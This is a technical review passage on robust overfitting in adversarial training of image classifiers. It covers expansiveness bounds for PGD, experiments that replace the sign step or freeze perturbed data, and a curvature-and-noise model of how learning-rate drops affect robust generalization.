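A small change in the weights can abruptly change the perturbation PGD produces, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the weight change moves an entry g from −0.0001 to 0.0001, a step of size 2/255 moves the corresponding pixel value up by 2/255 instead of down by the same amount. If the attack used tanh(10g) instead of the sign of g, the two steps would differ by only a thousandth as much.

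The bound allows the attack used for training, with expansiveness q_train, to differ from the one used for evaluation, with expansiveness q_eval:

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{2L(L+Mq_{\text{eval}})}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{L_z q_{\text{train}}}{\beta}\Big)^{t}+2MP\,\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

Here M is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the input, β bounds how fast the loss gradient changes with the weights, d is the input dimension, and P is the probability that the two runs end within a chosen distance of each other. For attacks with bounded expansiveness, the last term disappears and the bound falls as 1/n. For sign-based PGD, the bound keeps a constant term of order ε√d however large n is.

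That constant may come from the proof rather than from PGD. Xiao and colleagues show that if an attack finds the worst perturbation, the adversarial loss changes no faster with the weights than the ordinary loss does, even when the perturbation itself changes abruptly. The other term is no more useful for prediction. Its sum at least doubles with every step, so it exceeds 10¹⁵ after 50 steps, and one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps. The theory indicates that more expansive attacks and larger ε should widen the gap, but it does not predict how large the error will be or at which epoch overfitting will begin.

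### Replacing the sign function

To test the idea, Tian and Mao replaced the sign of the gradient g in the training attack with tanh(sg), which is nearly linear for small s and close to the sign function for large s. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at ε = 8/255 with ten attack steps. Lower values of s gave smaller generalization gaps. On CIFAR-10 with s = 100,000, error on test images under the training attack rose after the first learning-rate drop, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but with s = 10 it did not. Using the raw gradient also kept the gap small throughout training.

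The networks trained with the raw gradient, or with a low s, were still highly vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their training images. The training attacks may have been so weak that they in effect reduced ε. If a gradient entry is 0.001, tanh(10g) makes each step 1% as long as a sign step, and ten steps of nominal size 2/255 move the pixel value by only 0.2/255. Weak attacks cause little overfitting, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of expansiveness from that of attack strength.

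A second experiment used a family of steepest-ascent attacks indexed by p. At p = ∞ the attack is sign-based PGD, at p = 2 it follows the normalized gradient, and at p = 1 each step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. Tian and Mao scaled the steps so that the regions searched at each step had equal volume across attacks. There was no overfitting at p = 1, but nearly all attacks with p of 1.3 or more produced gaps above 30 points. The attack at p = 2 doesn't take signs but still caused overfitting, so the sign function can't be the only cause. Tian and Mao prove that all the mappings in this family react sharply to small gradients, and more sharply as p grows. But attack strength could again explain the results, because ten steps at p = 1 can change at most ten of an image's 3,072 values.

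### Data that become harder to learn from

An attack can make training images hard to generalize from even if it doesn't adapt to the weights of the network being trained. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) ran adversarial training and saved the network at many checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they attacked every training and test image once and saved the perturbed images. They then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

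| Dataset | ε | Test error, earlier checkpoint | Test error, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.6% (80th) | 23.9% (120th) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 19% (80th) | 49.0% (120th) |
| Ten-class ImageNet subset | 4/255 | 21.7% (20th) | 38.5% (60th) |

The increases coincided with robust overfitting in the original runs. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, where robust overfitting did not occur, the new networks' error stayed low throughout. With stronger weight decay in the adversarial run, both the robust generalization gap and the new networks' error were lower.

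Each new network started from random weights, so its difficulty must come from the frozen images and not from the weights the adversarial run had reached. Frozen perturbations also have an expansiveness of zero with respect to the new network's weights, so expansiveness can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues' frozen images, which caused overfitting at 16/255, support the same conclusion. However, the attack uses the true label of every image, including the test images. Early perturbations may follow such regular patterns that they help reveal the label, which could partly explain the very low initial error.

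Tian and Mao relate the difficulty to how much the result of an attack depends on its starting point. Let A_t(x + ρ) be the attacked image at checkpoint t when PGD starts from x + ρ, and let ρ and ρ′ be independent random points in the ball of allowed perturbations. The local dispersion at x is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\big\|A_t(x+\rho)-A_t(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2 .$$

If every starting point leads to the same perturbation, the dispersion is zero. If each of 3,072 pixel values is instead shifted by +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability, the dispersion is about 6, although the attacked image is equally far from the original in both cases.

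Tian and Mao estimated dispersion from 250 pairs of starting points per test image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both dispersion and the new networks' test error increased during adversarial training. Meanwhile, the attacked images moved closer to the originals while the angles between them widened. They conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more complicated as the network memorizes training images, so the most harmful direction changes from point to point.

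Their theorem bounds the generalization gap on the frozen data by a term proportional to the square root of average dispersion, plus a term proportional to ε and a constant, all divided by the square root of the sample size. The theorem, as stated, covers a single fixed classifier, not one that training has chosen using the same sample. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller bound with no dispersion term. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem, and they show a correlation in time. The account doesn't predict when dispersion will rise, and the experiments used only one ε per dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings together the work on expansiveness and dispersion, still describes the understanding of robust overfitting as far from conclusive.

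### Training as a noisy dynamical system

In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and Zhang try to follow the bound itself through training. They model SGD with momentum, which keeps a running sum v of past gradients:

$$v_{t+1}=\kappa v_t+\nabla\hat L_\varepsilon(w_t)+\xi_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha v_{t+1}.$$

The momentum parameter κ is 0.9 in their experiments, L̂_ε is the adversarial training loss, and ξ_t is the noise from using a small batch instead of the whole training set. Near a reference point, they approximate the loss by a quadratic with Hessian H. The weights and v together then follow a linear recursion, which they use to calculate the mean and covariance Σ_t of the weights at step t over random choices of batches.

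They combine this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to the average loss over a distribution of weights Q_t rather than to one network. It penalizes the divergence between Q_t and a distribution P fixed before training:

$$\mathbb E_{Q_t}[\text{test loss}]\ \le\ \hat L_\varepsilon(\tilde w_t)+b_t+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H_t\Sigma_t)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)}{\sqrt n}+\text{remainder}.$$

Here w̃_t is the reference point, and b_t accounts for the distance between it and the mean weights. The term ½Tr(HΣ) is the curvature-weighted variance. If the loss along one direction is ½λw² and w has variance σ², the variance adds ½λσ² to the average loss, so the same variance raises the loss more where the curvature λ is larger.

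### What a learning-rate drop does

Let λ be the curvature along one direction and γ the variance of the gradient noise there. Once the weights have settled at a learning rate α, the model gives

$$\tfrac12\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\alpha\gamma}{2(1-\kappa)}\cdot\frac{1}{2-\alpha\lambda/(1+\kappa)} .$$

The weights can settle only where the curvature λ of the loss is below 2(1 + κ)/α, where κ is the momentum and α is the learning rate. With κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions that it can enter after the rate drops. This fits Rice and colleagues' result on SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01 and overfitting began before the first drop.

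Xu and Zhang estimated curvature and noise at every epoch for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using the 20 most sharply curved directions. From epoch 100 to epoch 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the noise about doubled. The table applies those factors to a direction with illustrative starting values of λ = 20 and γ = 1.

| Stage | α | λ | γ | ½λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
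| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.528 |
| Soon after the first drop | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Epoch 150, before the second drop | 0.01 | 80 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Soon after the second drop | 0.001 | 80 | 2 | 0.005 |

The first learning-rate drop makes the updates smaller before the curvature changes, so the weights scatter less and the term shrinks. As training continues, curvature and noise grow and the term more than doubles. Xu and Zhang use this to explain why robust test error falls just after the drop and then rises. In clean training, curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second drop.

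In this formula, however, the growth comes mostly from the noise. Sharper curvature increases the effect of each deviation but also pulls the weights closer together, and the two effects nearly cancel. If only λ had risen from 20 to 80, the term would have grown by 20%.

### Problems with the curvature account

The second learning-rate drop fits the explanation less well. It sharply cuts the curvature-weighted variance again, yet Xu and Zhang report that robust test accuracy falls further in the final stage. The variance may therefore track the error only between drops.

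The effect of batch size is another difficulty. Larger batches have less gradient noise, which should reduce the curvature-weighted variance, but they led to worse robust test performance late in training. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the divergence term, which grows when the weights are less scattered, but they explain the late rise within a run by a different term.

A more basic objection is that the variance term is part of the average training loss over Q_t, so an increase in it raises training and test loss together, whereas in robust overfitting the gap between them grows. Only the divergence term and the constants separate the two losses in the bound, and the main estimated part of the divergence stays roughly constant between drops.

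If the loss is approximately linear in the input, an ℓ2 attack adds ε times the length of the input gradient to the loss. Xu and Zhang use this to derive an extra curvature term proportional to ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, which their experiments use, the corresponding term counts only pixel values whose gradient is exactly zero, so it will usually vanish. The measurements are more persuasive than the theory. Curvature, noise and the curvature-weighted variance all tended to increase with ε across radii of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. That agrees with the growth in overfitting up to 8/255 but not with the milder overfitting that Wei, Guo and Wang found at 12/255.

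The account predicts improvement and then deterioration after a drop, and larger curvature at larger ε. It doesn't predict the epoch at which deterioration starts, because that depends on how fast curvature and noise grow, which has to be measured. It doesn't predict an error value either. With n = 50,000, each direction whose variance shrinks tenfold adds about 0.005 to the bound. The total is minor for 20 directions but would exceed 50,000 if the variance shrank that much for all of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Xu and Zhang use the leading directions to follow trends and don't treat the estimates as calibrated bounds.

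### Flattening the loss by perturbing the weights

If sharp curvature is harmful, training should improve when it avoids sharp regions. Adversarial weight perturbation does this by shifting the weights in a direction that raises the loss, then choosing the update that lowers the loss at the shifted weights. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, it limited the growth of curvature and gradient noise late in training, controlled the curvature-weighted variance better, and improved robust generalization.

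The method also left the training loss high, and the estimated terms for the drift of the mean weights gradually diverged. Xu and Zhang conclude that it may penalize curvature too much. They argue that a network needs some sharply curved directions to fit attacked images, because those directions carry robust features. They suggest penalizing curvature selectively but leave designing such a method to future work.
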